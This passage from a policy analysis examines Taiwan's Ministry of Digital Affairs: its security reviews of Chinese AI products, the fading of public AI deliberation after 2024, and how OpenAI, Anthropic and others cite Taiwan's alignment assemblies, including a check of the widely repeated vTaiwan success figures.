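Premise 1 is true of some evidence. Publishing intelligence about a supplier might expose a source, and the American Chamber of Commerce asked MODA to protect the trade secrets in companies' component lists. But the ministry gave its reasons for banning DeepSeek in public, and the bureau published its test results. MODA is less open about the findings of its product reviews. In its answers to common questions, it responds to one about whether it provides a list by explaining that it shares the findings with government agencies as intelligence. Publishing a list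 of brands is evidently possible, because National Yunlin University of Science and Technology put its own online in June 2026, naming DeepSeek, Lenovo computers, DJI drones and several makers of 3D printers.

Outsiders may also know something that officials have missed. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights and some scholars opposed the government's plan for electronic identity cards, warning of surveillance and data leaks, risks they could identify without access to state secrets. The cabinet suspended the plan in January 2021.

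The DeepSeek ban is a good example for premise 2, because officials could already type confidential material into a new foreign chatbot and two months of consultation would have come too late. Urgency is a much weaker excuse for the seven-day consultation on the review rules. MODA defended the short consultation by saying that the policy had existed for years. President Lai had signed the amended Act on 24 September, so a 60-day consultation starting that day would have ended on 23 November, one day before the real one closed. The ministry would have needed a draft ready by 24 September, but it had been preparing the law for two years. It issued the rules on 19 December and backdated them to 1 December, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (December 2025)* (2025).

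Random invitations and identity checks weaken premise 3 but do not refute it, because participants could still repeat false claims they had read elsewhere. The same is true of voters, and Taiwan still holds elections even though China tries to influence them. In 2023, while announcing the results of two public workshops on AI, Tang warned that authoritarian regimes could use AI to disrupt democracy. The danger was a reason to design the next deliberation carefully, and the ministry used random invitations a few months later.

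Premise 4 is convincing for the Act, which legislators from rival parties debated and passed, but less so for decisions made under it. Voters cannot judge a finding they do not know about, and a company cannot easily appeal it. The final rules let MODA consult businesses but do not give a product's maker a right to notice or a hearing.

MODA replies that the rules govern the state's own equipment, much as a company decides which software its staff may use. This argument is strong for software that handles tax records but weaker in schools, where the choice of software affects what pupils can learn. It does not apply to the block on Xiaohongshu, which affected private users. Global Voices reported in 2024 that Lee Yuh-jye, a member of the TAIDE team, thought a country as democratic as Taiwan could not ban even TikTok, let alone Baidu's chatbot, and should give people a Taiwanese alternative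 instead. The government went further than Lee expected when it blocked Xiaohongshu.

The argument therefore justifies keeping some evidence secret and, in an emergency, acting before consulting the public, but not excluding the public from decisions about the lasting rules that follow. For instance, a temporary ban could expire after six months unless the ministry published its reasons and consulted the people affected.

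### May an agency use a Taiwanese model with a Chinese base?

Suppose a company in Taipei adapts Alibaba's Qwen for Taiwanese users, and a city government wants to run the adapted model on its own servers to answer residents' questions about services.

The city could not download Qwen directly, because its developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company. MODA can classify a mainland brand as dangerous without examining it further. The review rules define a mainland brand as a product supplied by a company registered under mainland law, and MODA's published answers also count companies from Hong Kong and Macau as mainland ones. Under the official explanation, a product from another country's company does not become a mainland brand just because some components came from China. According to MODA's published answers, the restriction in principle applies only to the final product. On that reading, the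 Taipei company's model is not a mainland brand, and the city may use it unless MODA finds it dangerous for some other reason.

The rule makes sense for a Taiwanese router with a Chinese plug but fits language models badly, because almost all the knowledge in an adapted model may come from its base model. The rules do not specify how much a developer must change before Alibaba's model becomes a Taiwanese product. The ban would be easy to evade if renaming the model were enough, but if no amount of retraining were enough, the "final product" test would mean nothing for models.

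If city officials had doubts about the model, the city government would report it to MODA. On the reporting form, the city would give the maker's nationality, a list of components and where the product stores personal data. MODA would then examine the components and assess the possible effects on national interests, the running of government and social stability. It could ask companies or scholars for advice. For a difficult case, it could call a meeting with the National Security Council, the National Security Bureau and four ministries or councils, but the rules reserve no place for residents.

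The evidence against the Chinese apps would apply only partly to a model run on the city's own servers. Such a model need not send data to China, which removes the main concern in MODA's original statement about DeepSeek. It could still have weak safeguards, which is why the institute advised against DeepSeek's downloadable model. It could also still be politically biased, but it is unclear whether that counts as a cyber security problem. The Act defines cyber security as protection against things like unauthorised access, leaks and tampering, and a chatbot calling Taiwan a province of China involves nothing of this kind. MODA would have to argue that such answers endanger cyber security indirectly and affect government operations or social stability, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one.

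This is where citizens could help. MODA's own open-source handbook of December 2025 recommends that agencies obtain a list of a program's software components. It also argues that officials should not design a system's requirements behind closed doors, and should involve developers, front-line staff and the public. The city could apply both ideas in four steps:

1. Security specialists test the model for leaks and weak safeguards, and reject it if it fails.
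2. Researchers put the same questions about Taiwan to this model, to its Qwen base and to TAIDE, in both Traditional and Simplified characters, and publish the answers.
3. The city invites residents at random to discuss the results in small groups, with information on cost and quality.
4. MODA and the city reply to each recommendation and give reasons for any they reject.

The residents would consider what an acceptable model may do, but would not vote on whether the software is secure. They might allow it to translate forms but not to answer pupils' questions about history, or insist that the chatbot tell users it is built on a Chinese model. They might also prefer TAIDE even if its answers were less fluent. MODA would keep the final decision and could withhold particular intelligence, but it would have to say that it had done so.

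## Taiwan's digital democracy programme after the 2024 change of government

In March 2024, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) held a deliberative poll, the last known alignment assembly. A city that wanted residents to judge an AI model could copy it. Two months after the poll, Taiwan had a new president and MODA had a new minister with different priorities.

### A new president from the same party

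Lai Ching-te succeeded Tsai Ing-wen as president on 20 May 2024. Both belong to the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). The DPP had already lost its legislative majority in the January election, and the new legislators took their seats on 1 February, seven weeks before the deliberative poll. The main change for digital policy in May was that Huang Yen-nun replaced Audrey Tang as minister at MODA.

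Huang, the new minister, called scams the public's main concern and promised to cut the ministry's overseas travel budget to help pay for fighting them, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister Huang Unveil the three arrows for Digital Development*. Huang also wanted AI, software and cyber security to become trillion-dollar industries (in Taiwan dollars) by 2026. Taiwan Today's *MODA Minister Huang unveils digital development strategy* (2024) reports that Huang promised more money for research as well.

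Premier Cho Jung-tai approved Huang's departure in August 2025 (Focus Taiwan, *Yennun Huang to stand down as digital affairs minister*, 2025). Deputy minister Lin Yi-jing succeeded Huang in a reshuffle of 16 top officials (Focus Taiwan, *Deputy Minister Lin Yi-jing to head Ministry of Digital Affairs*, 2025). Lin said MODA's core mission was to create an environment in which the AI, cyber security and information services industries can thrive (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *New Minister of Digital Affairs Lin Yi-jing Takes Office*, 2025).

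| Minister | In office | Stated priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Audrey Tang | August 2022 to May 2024 | Eight themes in 2023, including network resilience, digital government and empowering digital citizens |
| Huang Yen-nun | May 2024 to August 2025 | Fighting fraud, digital resilience, the digital economy |
| Lin Yi-jing | Since 1 September 2025 | The AI industry, cyber security, fighting fraud, digital government |

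Tang's eight themes, which appear in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' budget for 2025, were broad enough to cover almost anything the ministry did, but one was about citizens' power, and neither successor's list has an equivalent.

### Deliberations since the March 2024 poll

MODA ran a Polis survey, two workshops and the poll in the ten months from May 2023, but it has held no known public deliberation on AI in the 32 months since the poll. The menu of MODA's website, which names Lin as minister, still lists the workshops and the poll among the ministry's major policies, but nothing later. The 15 announcements on its *Press Releases* page from 21 September to 3 December 2026 include a hackathon and a meeting with content and AI companies, but no deliberation. These pages could omit a deliberation held by a city or another ministry.

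Other kinds of participation continued. During his presidential campaign, Lai had promised to set up civic technology trials, in which volunteer programmers and other outside teams build public services with local governments. MODA told the legislature in April 2026 that there had been eight such projects. In 2025, teams worked with Taoyuan, Kaohsiung, Tainan and Taitung on matters such as disaster response and early treatment for children.

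The Presidential Hackathon, a yearly competition to improve public services, has also continued. In May and June 2024 its organisers collected 370 wishes from the public to guide the competing teams, and in November 2026 MODA named the year's best international teams. Both programmes let people suggest or build a service, but neither involves a cross-section of the population in weighing a policy.

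The government's Join platform also stayed open. Officials used it to collect comments on the AI Basic Act in 2024 and on the cyber security review rules in 2025. No known count compares its petitions, users or official replies before and after May 2024, so it is unclear whether Join has become more or less active.

### Money for participation

MODA's 2025 budget shows a clearer change. The figures below are in millions of Taiwan dollars and exclude the ministry's two agencies. They probably come from the cabinet's draft budget, before the legislature cut it.

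| Item | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ministry | 2,793 | 2,108 | −25% |
| Programme that includes the Ideathon | 34.3 | 18.3 | −47% |
| Presidential Hackathon (domestic competition) | 20.9 | 10.5 | −50% |
| International policy, including civic technology | 83.3 | 59.0 | −29% |
| Communication network resilience | 282.1 | 199.3 | −29% |

The Ideathon, which led to the 2023 survey and workshops, and the Hackathon each lost about half their funding, twice the ministry's average cut. But network resilience, one of Huang's three priorities, also lost more than the average, so a smaller budget does not prove that a minister had lost interest. The ministry's total for 2025 was still higher than the NT$1,982 million it spent in 2023.

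The budget provides for 284 staff but does not show how many work on participation. Its list of tasks puts open government in the same entry as press relations and liaison with the legislature. It has no separate spending line for public deliberation, but this is weak evidence of decline, because the document also omits the March poll from its review of the ministry's work in the first half of 2024.

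The legislature then also cut 10 per cent from the money that government bodies had budgeted for commissioned work in 2025, on a proposal from the Taiwan People's Party, according to the financial news site cnyes. MODA had paid universities to run its assemblies as commissioned work. If applied evenly, the cut would have taken about NT$1.8 million from the Ideathon.

Legislators also froze some items, so agencies could not spend the money until the legislature released it. A commentary on newcongress.tw (2025) explains how even a small freeze can stop a project. For example, if the organiser of a film screening loses access only to the money for the screening rights, the venue and speakers are of little use.

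In 2026, the delay in passing the budget probably did more harm than the cuts to it. The legislature passed that year's budget on 14 August, after a record 266 days (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact*, 2026). Taiwanese agencies generally cannot start new projects until the budget passes. The legislature cut the budget by 1.689 per cent, which the opposition KMT's caucus leader called a gesture of "great goodwill" and the cabinet called "irrational" (Focus Taiwan, *KMT, Cabinet trade barbs over cuts to central government budget*, 2026).

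### Growth in anti-fraud work and the AI industry

Anti-fraud work grew quickly over the same period. By March 2026 the public had sent more than 610,000 reports to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' reporting system, leading to the removal of nearly 300,000 illegal or fraudulent messages, according to the ministry's *MODA's Four Major Policy Initiatives Yields Remarkable Results in Taiwan's Digital Transformation*. Meta also used the reported messages to train its detection system. Far more people took part in this than in any of the assemblies, but they supplied evidence under rules that others had written.

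The government plans to spend far more on turning Taiwan into an "AI island" than MODA spends on participation. Mok and Chu put the cost of the plan's ten AI projects at more than NT$30 billion in the draft budget for 2026 and possibly more than NT$100 billion over several years. They name silicon photonics, quantum computing and robotics among its main technologies. Liu (2026) reports that the government also plans to raise its whole technology budget by 6.2 per cent in 2027, to NT$176.8 billion.

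MODA's share of this work includes providing computing power. On taking office, Lin promised start-ups free use of AI chips, the Taipei Times reported. The ministry had 40 such chips, which 186 companies had used by the end of 2025 to develop 266 models and services. It planned to have 140 chips by the end of 2026. It also opened and expanded the sovereign corpus of Taiwanese training text.

Some of this growth is still mostly unrealised. MODA has a fund of NT$10 billion for AI and digital start-ups, but by February 2026 it had approved only six investments, worth about NT$76 million, or less than 1 per cent of the fund.

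### vTaiwan and Tang outside the ministry

vTaiwan has kept going on a smaller scale since its revival. In the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's article, Peter Cui describes work with the Open Parliament Project to collect opinions on parliamentary reform, and global surveys of the tools and methods that people use for digital participation. The volunteers have also tried using generative AI to transcribe discussions and group similar opinions.

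vTaiwan's Polis discussion in late 2024 drew 56 people, compared with 1,737 for the Uber debate in 2015. Turnout partly depends on the topic, and taxi drivers had their incomes at stake. But in 2015 vTaiwan also had officials who had agreed to respond. Cui notes that deliberation on AI requires experts and clear preparatory material, because many participants know little about the technology. Without a partner in government, volunteers have to arrange both themselves.

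Tang has continued the work abroad as Taiwan's cyber ambassador-at-large, a post that is not tied to one country. In this role, Tang can explain Taiwan's methods to foreign governments and companies but cannot commission a poll in Taiwan. Tang also tries out tools built by others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) names Tang among the most active users of Habermolt, a system built in Singapore. Habermolt creates an AI agent that learns a user's views and argues for them in online deliberations. The user can read and correct what the agent said.

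The foundation's article reports on a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, where 57 participants ended the day with a Polis poll. The statement they agreed on most was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives. One project at the workshop, Team Mirai, had a more direct route into politics than Taiwan's assemblies did. It is a Japanese party that uses a chatbot to turn citizens' complaints into policy proposals, and it won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026. Its own legislators can introduce the proposals, so it does not need a sympathetic minister.

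### Three explanations for the gap

One explanation is that the assemblies depended on Tang. The timing fits, and MODA's founding statute did not require any successor to continue them. But a lack of experience is unlikely to be the whole reason. Isabel Hou, who became deputy minister in 2025, came from the Taiwan AI Academy, according to AmCham Taiwan's *“AI Action Cabinet 2.0” to Drive Reform Agenda* (2025). MODA says the academy's foundation had worked with it on the assemblies' activities. MODA has held no known assembly since Hou arrived.

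A divided legislature could also explain the gap, if MODA asked for money for new assemblies and the opposition refused it. The DPP was already in the minority when MODA held the March 2024 poll, although the previous legislature had approved that year's budget. It also seems to have been the cabinet that halved the Ideathon and Hackathon money. Opposition legislators did not single out participation either. In June 2026 one of them proposed taking NT$10 million from the national cyber security institute after reports that staff had improperly accessed sensitive data, according to CNA's *資安院內部駭侵案 數發部承認管理疏失6月底檢討* (2026). Divided government better explains the first half of 2026, when agencies were waiting for a budget.

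The third possibility is that the government chose to prioritise industry and security over participation. Huang's and Lin's statements support this most directly. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第11次主管會議紀錄* (2025), Huang told officials in April 2025 to build a social consensus on the AI bill through dialogue with industry, government, academia and research bodies, a list that did not include ordinary citizens.

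But the shift was less abrupt than the change of minister suggests. The cabinet had sent its main anti-fraud bill to the legislature in May 2024, and Tang's last poll was about false and misleading content online. Huang continued to work on much of the same subject but stopped polling the public about it. Lai's civic technology trials also show that the new government did not reject public involvement in general.

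Three kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- **MODA's plans from early 2024.** If Tang's staff had scheduled another assembly and Huang cancelled it, the change of minister was decisive.
- **Budget requests for each programme.** If MODA requested money for assemblies and legislators cut or froze it, the opposition was responsible.
- **Participation in other ministries.** If it also fell in ministries that Tang never led, the cause was probably wider than one person's departure.

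On the public evidence, the most likely cause of what happened in 2024 and 2025 is a change of priorities under a new minister. This combines the first and third explanations, because a programme that depends on one minister's enthusiasm ends when the next minister has other priorities.

### Has participation become routine or faded?

One view is that participation no longer needs a special programme, because every ministry has participation officers and Join collects comments and petitions. On this view, Taiwan needed vTaiwan when officials were not used to public participation, and it needed the assemblies when generative AI was new. A government can also act on a deliberation without repeating it. In 2025, for example, MODA and the government's personnel agency set up an office to train civil servants in AI, an idea that respondents to the 2023 survey had supported.

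The opposing view is that what remains is weaker, because the government now consults routinely but does not regularly hold deliberations on AI. On Join, people usually comment individually on a draft that officials have already written, without hearing opposing arguments or questioning experts. The comment period can also be very short, as it was for the cyber security review rules. For the assessments of AI's effects on children and human rights that followed the AI Basic Act, MODA consulted specialists and the responsible ministries.

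## How Western AI laboratories and funders use Taiwan as an example

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) has held no known public deliberation on AI since March 2024, but people abroad still cite its earlier ones. "I mostly share what we tried in Taiwan," Audrey Tang, now cyber ambassador-at-large, said in June 2026, according to archive.tw (2026). Foreign visitors had been asking about Taiwan's experience for years. In 2023, the American law professor Lawrence Lessig asked Tang what he should "take back to the United States" to help democracy there, according to a MODA transcript.

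### What the laboratories, the press and Tang wrote

OpenAI and Anthropic both drew on Polis, the software Taiwan had helped make famous, but wrote very little about Taiwan. When OpenAI announced its grants for public input in May 2023, it used "democratic" in the input sense, to mean a process in which a broadly representative group deliberates and then decides openly. It listed Polis, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and the RadicalxChange Foundation, an American non-profit, among its inspirations. The announcement did not mention Taiwan, although OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had asked Tang that spring about Taiwan's experience with Polis.

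Anthropic also meant democratic input. Its *Collective Constitutional AI*, published that October, describes Polis as a tool that people use "all over the world" and attributes the choice of Polis to CIP's experience and Anthropic's earlier work with the Polis team. Tang appears only in the acknowledgements, and Anthropic's policy memo on the experiment also leaves out Taiwan. In an undated talk, however, Tang said that Anthropic acted while "referencing what we had tried in Taiwan". Anthropic's staff may well have had Taiwan in mind, since Tang had talked to some of them when they still worked at OpenAI, but they did not give it as a reason.

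TIME's 2023 profile of Tang cites the new alignment assemblies and credits the 2015 consultation on Uber with putting the public's recommendations into policy. That is a fair account of the new taxi rules, but it omits the fines and court cases that also put pressure on Uber. Tang told the magazine that the assemblies made AI development more democratic because "the people themselves" would decide how AI behaves. For Taiwan that was a hope, and there is still no public record of a model that changed because of what Taiwanese participants said.

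Tang's essays mix the two senses of "democratic". The 2019 New York Times essay is about participation, and in it Tang admits that the government does not have to follow vTaiwan's recommendations. In an October 2023 essay in The Strategist, Tang writes that the assemblies would help AI reflect the shared values "of the democratic world" and contrasts them with the threat from autocracies. That essay's main Taiwanese example is MODA's Polis survey of volunteers.

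Accounts differ on who started the assemblies. *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), credits CIP with creating them. Tang wrote in The Strategist that "together, we launched" them. Plurality, a 2024 book by Tang, the American economist Glen Weyl and dozens of collaborators, presents Taiwan as the pioneer. The dates support CIP's claim, although Tang led a session at CIP's first assembly in March 2023. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs became a partner on 25 May, the day OpenAI announced its grants, according to the ministry's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has Partnered with the International Organization* (2023).

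Tang's use of "we" can also mislead. Late in 2023, Tang told a committee on generative AI that "we have hosted four assemblies", according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Only one of the four was Taiwanese. *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024), by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), shows that CIP ran the other three with the US State Department's Summit for Democracy, OpenAI and Anthropic.

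Claims about the results have also grown stronger. Tang has said that Anthropic's own constitution "pales in comparison" with the public's version (Tang, undated), but Anthropic found the models trained on the two constitutions equally capable, helpful and harmless, and described the difference in bias as "clear but small". The Collective Intelligence Project wrote in its roadmap that the version of Claude released in March 2024 "was based on the constitution we created". Tang told British consultants only that one concern from the public's list, for disability rights, had reached that model.

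### How vTaiwan's success rate grew

The most widely repeated fact about Taiwan is that 80 per cent of vTaiwan's cases produced some result. *vTaiwan shows how democracy can be helped by technology* quoted an early version from Shuyang Lin, a vTaiwan contributor, in August 2018. Democracy Technologies notes that vTaiwan's website gave the rounded figure. In 2020 Divya Siddarth, who now leads CIP, repeated it in *Taiwan: Grassroots Digital Democracy That Works*, a study for RadicalxChange. Beth Noveck of New York University's Governance Lab cited it in written testimony to the US Congress (Noveck, 2021), and Weyl and Tang used it in *Plurality*.

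| Date | Who | The claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Shuyang Lin | 20 of "more than twenty-six" topics contributed to "decisive government action" | At most 77% |
| 2020 | Siddarth | 80% of cases led to "decisive government action" | Now describes vTaiwan and the Join platform together |
| March 2021 | Noveck | "Over 80 percent" of vTaiwan deliberations did so, because the process fosters consensus | A higher figure, with a cause added |
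| 2024 | *Plurality* | 80% of 28 issues led to "legislative action" | Government action has become legislation |

These changes are all small, and perhaps nobody meant to mislead. But 80 per cent of 28 issues is about 22. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang told OpenAI in spring 2023 that vTaiwan had "passed half a dozen laws, and regulations". Both figures can be right only if "legislative action" includes bills that never became law, such as the one on online alcohol sales. An American legislator reading *Plurality* would probably not realise that the term was so broad. Noveck's explanation is also doubtful, because vTaiwan took up only topics that an agency had agreed to answer for.

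Even the number of cases varies between sources. It is 30 issues in Tang's 2019 essay but 28 in *Plurality* five years later. In January 2020, Noveck asked Tang about a figure, apparently vTaiwan's caseload, and Tang replied that it had "not changed much" (archive.tw, 2020).

### Half the population

The claims about participation are less reliable than the success rate. Siddarth reports 10.5 million "active visitors" to the two platforms and concludes that almost half the country has participated, but the introduction to the same study gives the share as "more than half". Tang told the committee in 2023 that Join attracts 10 to 12 million participants every year. *Plurality* reports that about half the population has used Join over its lifetime, with an average of 11,000 unique visitors a day.

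These numbers are inconsistent. At 11,000 visitors a day, Join would have at most about 4 million different visitors a year, so Tang's annual figure is at least two and a half times too high unless that year was far busier than average. Visiting a website is also a weak form of participation, since the count would include people who read one petition and left.

*Plurality* also gives vTaiwan "about 200,000 users" at its peak, which is apparently the size of its mailing list.

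Some claims about the method also need correcting. Siddarth praises Polis for letting participants set the agenda themselves, but Tang told OpenAI that the organisers of the Uber and Airbnb debates first carefully wrote nine opening statements: three on participants' backgrounds, three giving the positions of government ministries and three giving those of outside groups, such as the taxi union. Coordinated accounts can also change Polis's consensus scores, although Tang called it "essentially clone proof" because 10,000 people who voted identically would become one point on its map.

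Weyl and Tang concede that tracing the effects of so many programmes is beyond their scope, so they cite national statistics instead. These include average growth of 3 per cent a year over a decade, compared with less than 2 per cent in the rich countries of the OECD. By their own figures, electronics and communications exports make up roughly 31 per cent of Taiwan's economy, and these exports explain its fast growth better than online deliberation does.

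### Who pays whom

Public documents show only a few payments.

| Who pays | Who receives | What for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit | Ten teams, including vTaiwan and its partners | Experiments in public input, $100,000 a team |
| Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network, OneProject, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Amaranth Foundation | CIP | Its work in general; CIP gives no amounts |
| MODA | Taiwanese universities | The 2023 survey and workshops and the 2024 poll |

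CIP says it is funded entirely by grant donations and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and MODA as partners. OpenAI wrote that it was "contributing to" CIP's assemblies but did not specify whether this meant money, staff time or something else. No known document shows either laboratory paying Taiwan's government.

The personal connections are closer than the financial ones. According to the Social Science Research Council, Weyl founded both a research group at Microsoft and RadicalxChange, which published Siddarth's study. Tang wrote *Plurality* with Weyl, and in 2023 passed Siddarth's study to an OpenAI researcher as evidence of how Taiwanese civil society leads policymaking. Siddarth helped to lead Anthropic's experiment, and Anthropic thanked Tang, Weyl and Noveck for their guidance. It is not improper for people with a shared interest to work together, but their connections mean that the same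 figure appearing in the RadicalxChange study, the congressional testimony and *Plurality* does not amount to three independent confirmations.

### What each side gains

By citing Taiwan, a laboratory gains a respectable precedent for consulting the public while remaining free to ignore the answer. OpenAI, for example, stated that the results of its experiments were not binding, "at least for now". The precedent differs somewhat because, in vTaiwan's best cases, a government agency had promised in advance to respond, and voters could remove the politicians above it.

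OpenAI was also interested in Taiwan because of its role in the chip supply chain. In *Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), Chahal, who worked on the company's geopolitics team, said that a study of how governments see AI risk would cover seven countries with a role in that supply chain. Tang agreed that Taiwan's factories were a "choke point" but spent much of the interview on participation, insisting that the ministry did not want to control the agenda of its deliberations. However, the organisers of MODA's poll a few months later chose its subject and wrote the proposals.

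Taiwan, which few states recognise, gains links with foreign governments and AI companies. In September 2023 Tang took part in a ministerial meeting of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. The Taipei Times reported that the US secretary of state spoke there and that Taiwan had joined as an observer that year. MODA named Anthropic among its "world-class partners" when it announced the 2024 poll (Ministry of Digital Affairs). In January 2026 Taiwan's foreign minister addressed a forum on AI and democracy that Tang hosted in Taipei, according to Boston Global Forum's *Minister Lin Chia-lung touts “tech governance” at AI x Democracy Forum*.

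CIP and its funders treat Taiwan as a proof of concept. A foundation that pays for an untried method wants to see a government use it. In 2024, CIP hoped to bring assemblies to five more regions. CIP's roadmap states that the Taiwanese assembly "formally identified public preferences" for AI policy, which overstates what a survey of volunteers can do.

### Criticism and replies

One complaint is that the story is too simple. Bertelsmann Stiftung says civic hackers, including Tang, made digital tools the "heart and soul" of Taiwan's democratic progress from 2012. A book by the scholar Fan, which the Taipei Times reviewed in 2021, starts a decade earlier, with public consensus conferences on national health insurance in 2002. Tang acknowledges this history, and told OpenAI that Taiwan had used randomly chosen groups to discuss health insurance. But the hacker story is easier to retell, and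 it makes Taiwan's success look as if others could copy it just by adopting the software.

This account also leaves out party politics. Siddarth wrote that Taiwan had "significantly repaired" its political divisions with the help of civic technology, but in January 2025 the opposition KMT proposed drastic cuts to MODA's budget. Hioe (2025) links this partly to the governing party's habit of presenting the ministry as one of its achievements. The claim in *Plurality* that Taiwan fought false information "without takedowns" also needs qualification. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedom, calls Taiwan's internet among the freest in Asia but reports concern about broad and opaque website blocking.

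Other critics object that foreigners admire a process that has largely stopped. Jason Hsu, who helped create vTaiwan, said that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018 and that legislators "don't take it seriously". Noveck, who had promoted vTaiwan for years, wrote that this confirmed what she had "long suspected and feared". People Powered, one of the groups that inspired OpenAI's grants, says vTaiwan is now "without direct government support" (quoted in *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない*, 2025).

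Tang's best reply is that the government took over the practice. Tang told Noveck in their 2020 conversation that the ministries' network of participation officers, which vTaiwan had inspired, had already handled 60 cases. Tang has since conceded part of the criticism, saying that a minister's projects "often fade when a new minister arrives" and that infrastructure budgets last longer because parliament has approved them (archive.tw, 2025). This fits the history of the assemblies, which MODA paid for as commissioned work and which stopped when Tang left.

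A harsher criticism is that companies use public deliberation to appear democratic while keeping control. A company can choose the question and the participants, decide how to turn their answers into rules, and then cite Taiwan as evidence that the approach works. OpenAI itself listed "participation washing" among the dangers when it announced its grants.

Tang and CIP can reply that they have always asked companies to do more than run surveys. Tang wrote in The Strategist that AI "should be run not by big tech". CIP's roadmap calls public input "necessary but not sufficient" and proposes permanent councils inside AI laboratories to represent the collective interest. Some of the industry's critics also treat Tang as an ally. *Reframing Impact* (2026), an AI Now Institute series that challenges the usual ways of talking about AI, includes a piece with Tang on democratisation. These replies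 clear Tang and CIP of wanting to provide cover for the companies, but the companies remain open to criticism because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have set up the kind of council CIP proposed.

### Public input after the turn to competition with China

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that "no single individual, company, or even country should dictate" decisions about how AI behaves. In 2025 it based its offer to other governments on American leadership in AI.

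OpenAI still includes public input in its work, but now mostly in its research and statements of principle, such as its 2025 survey and Altman's 2026 principles. It hardly mentions the idea when it argues for American AI abroad.

Anthropic's emphasis has moved in the same direction. In its 2023 post, the company worried about the "outsized role" that developers play in choosing a model's values. Its 2026 essay on competition with China is about which countries lead in AI and how export controls on chips can keep democracies ahead, though its policy page still lists the aim of giving more people a say.

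In 2023, Tang hoped for "a race to safety, rather than a race to power". In an argument about export controls, Taiwan matters because of its factories, and OpenAI's geopolitics researcher had put it on the list for the same reason.
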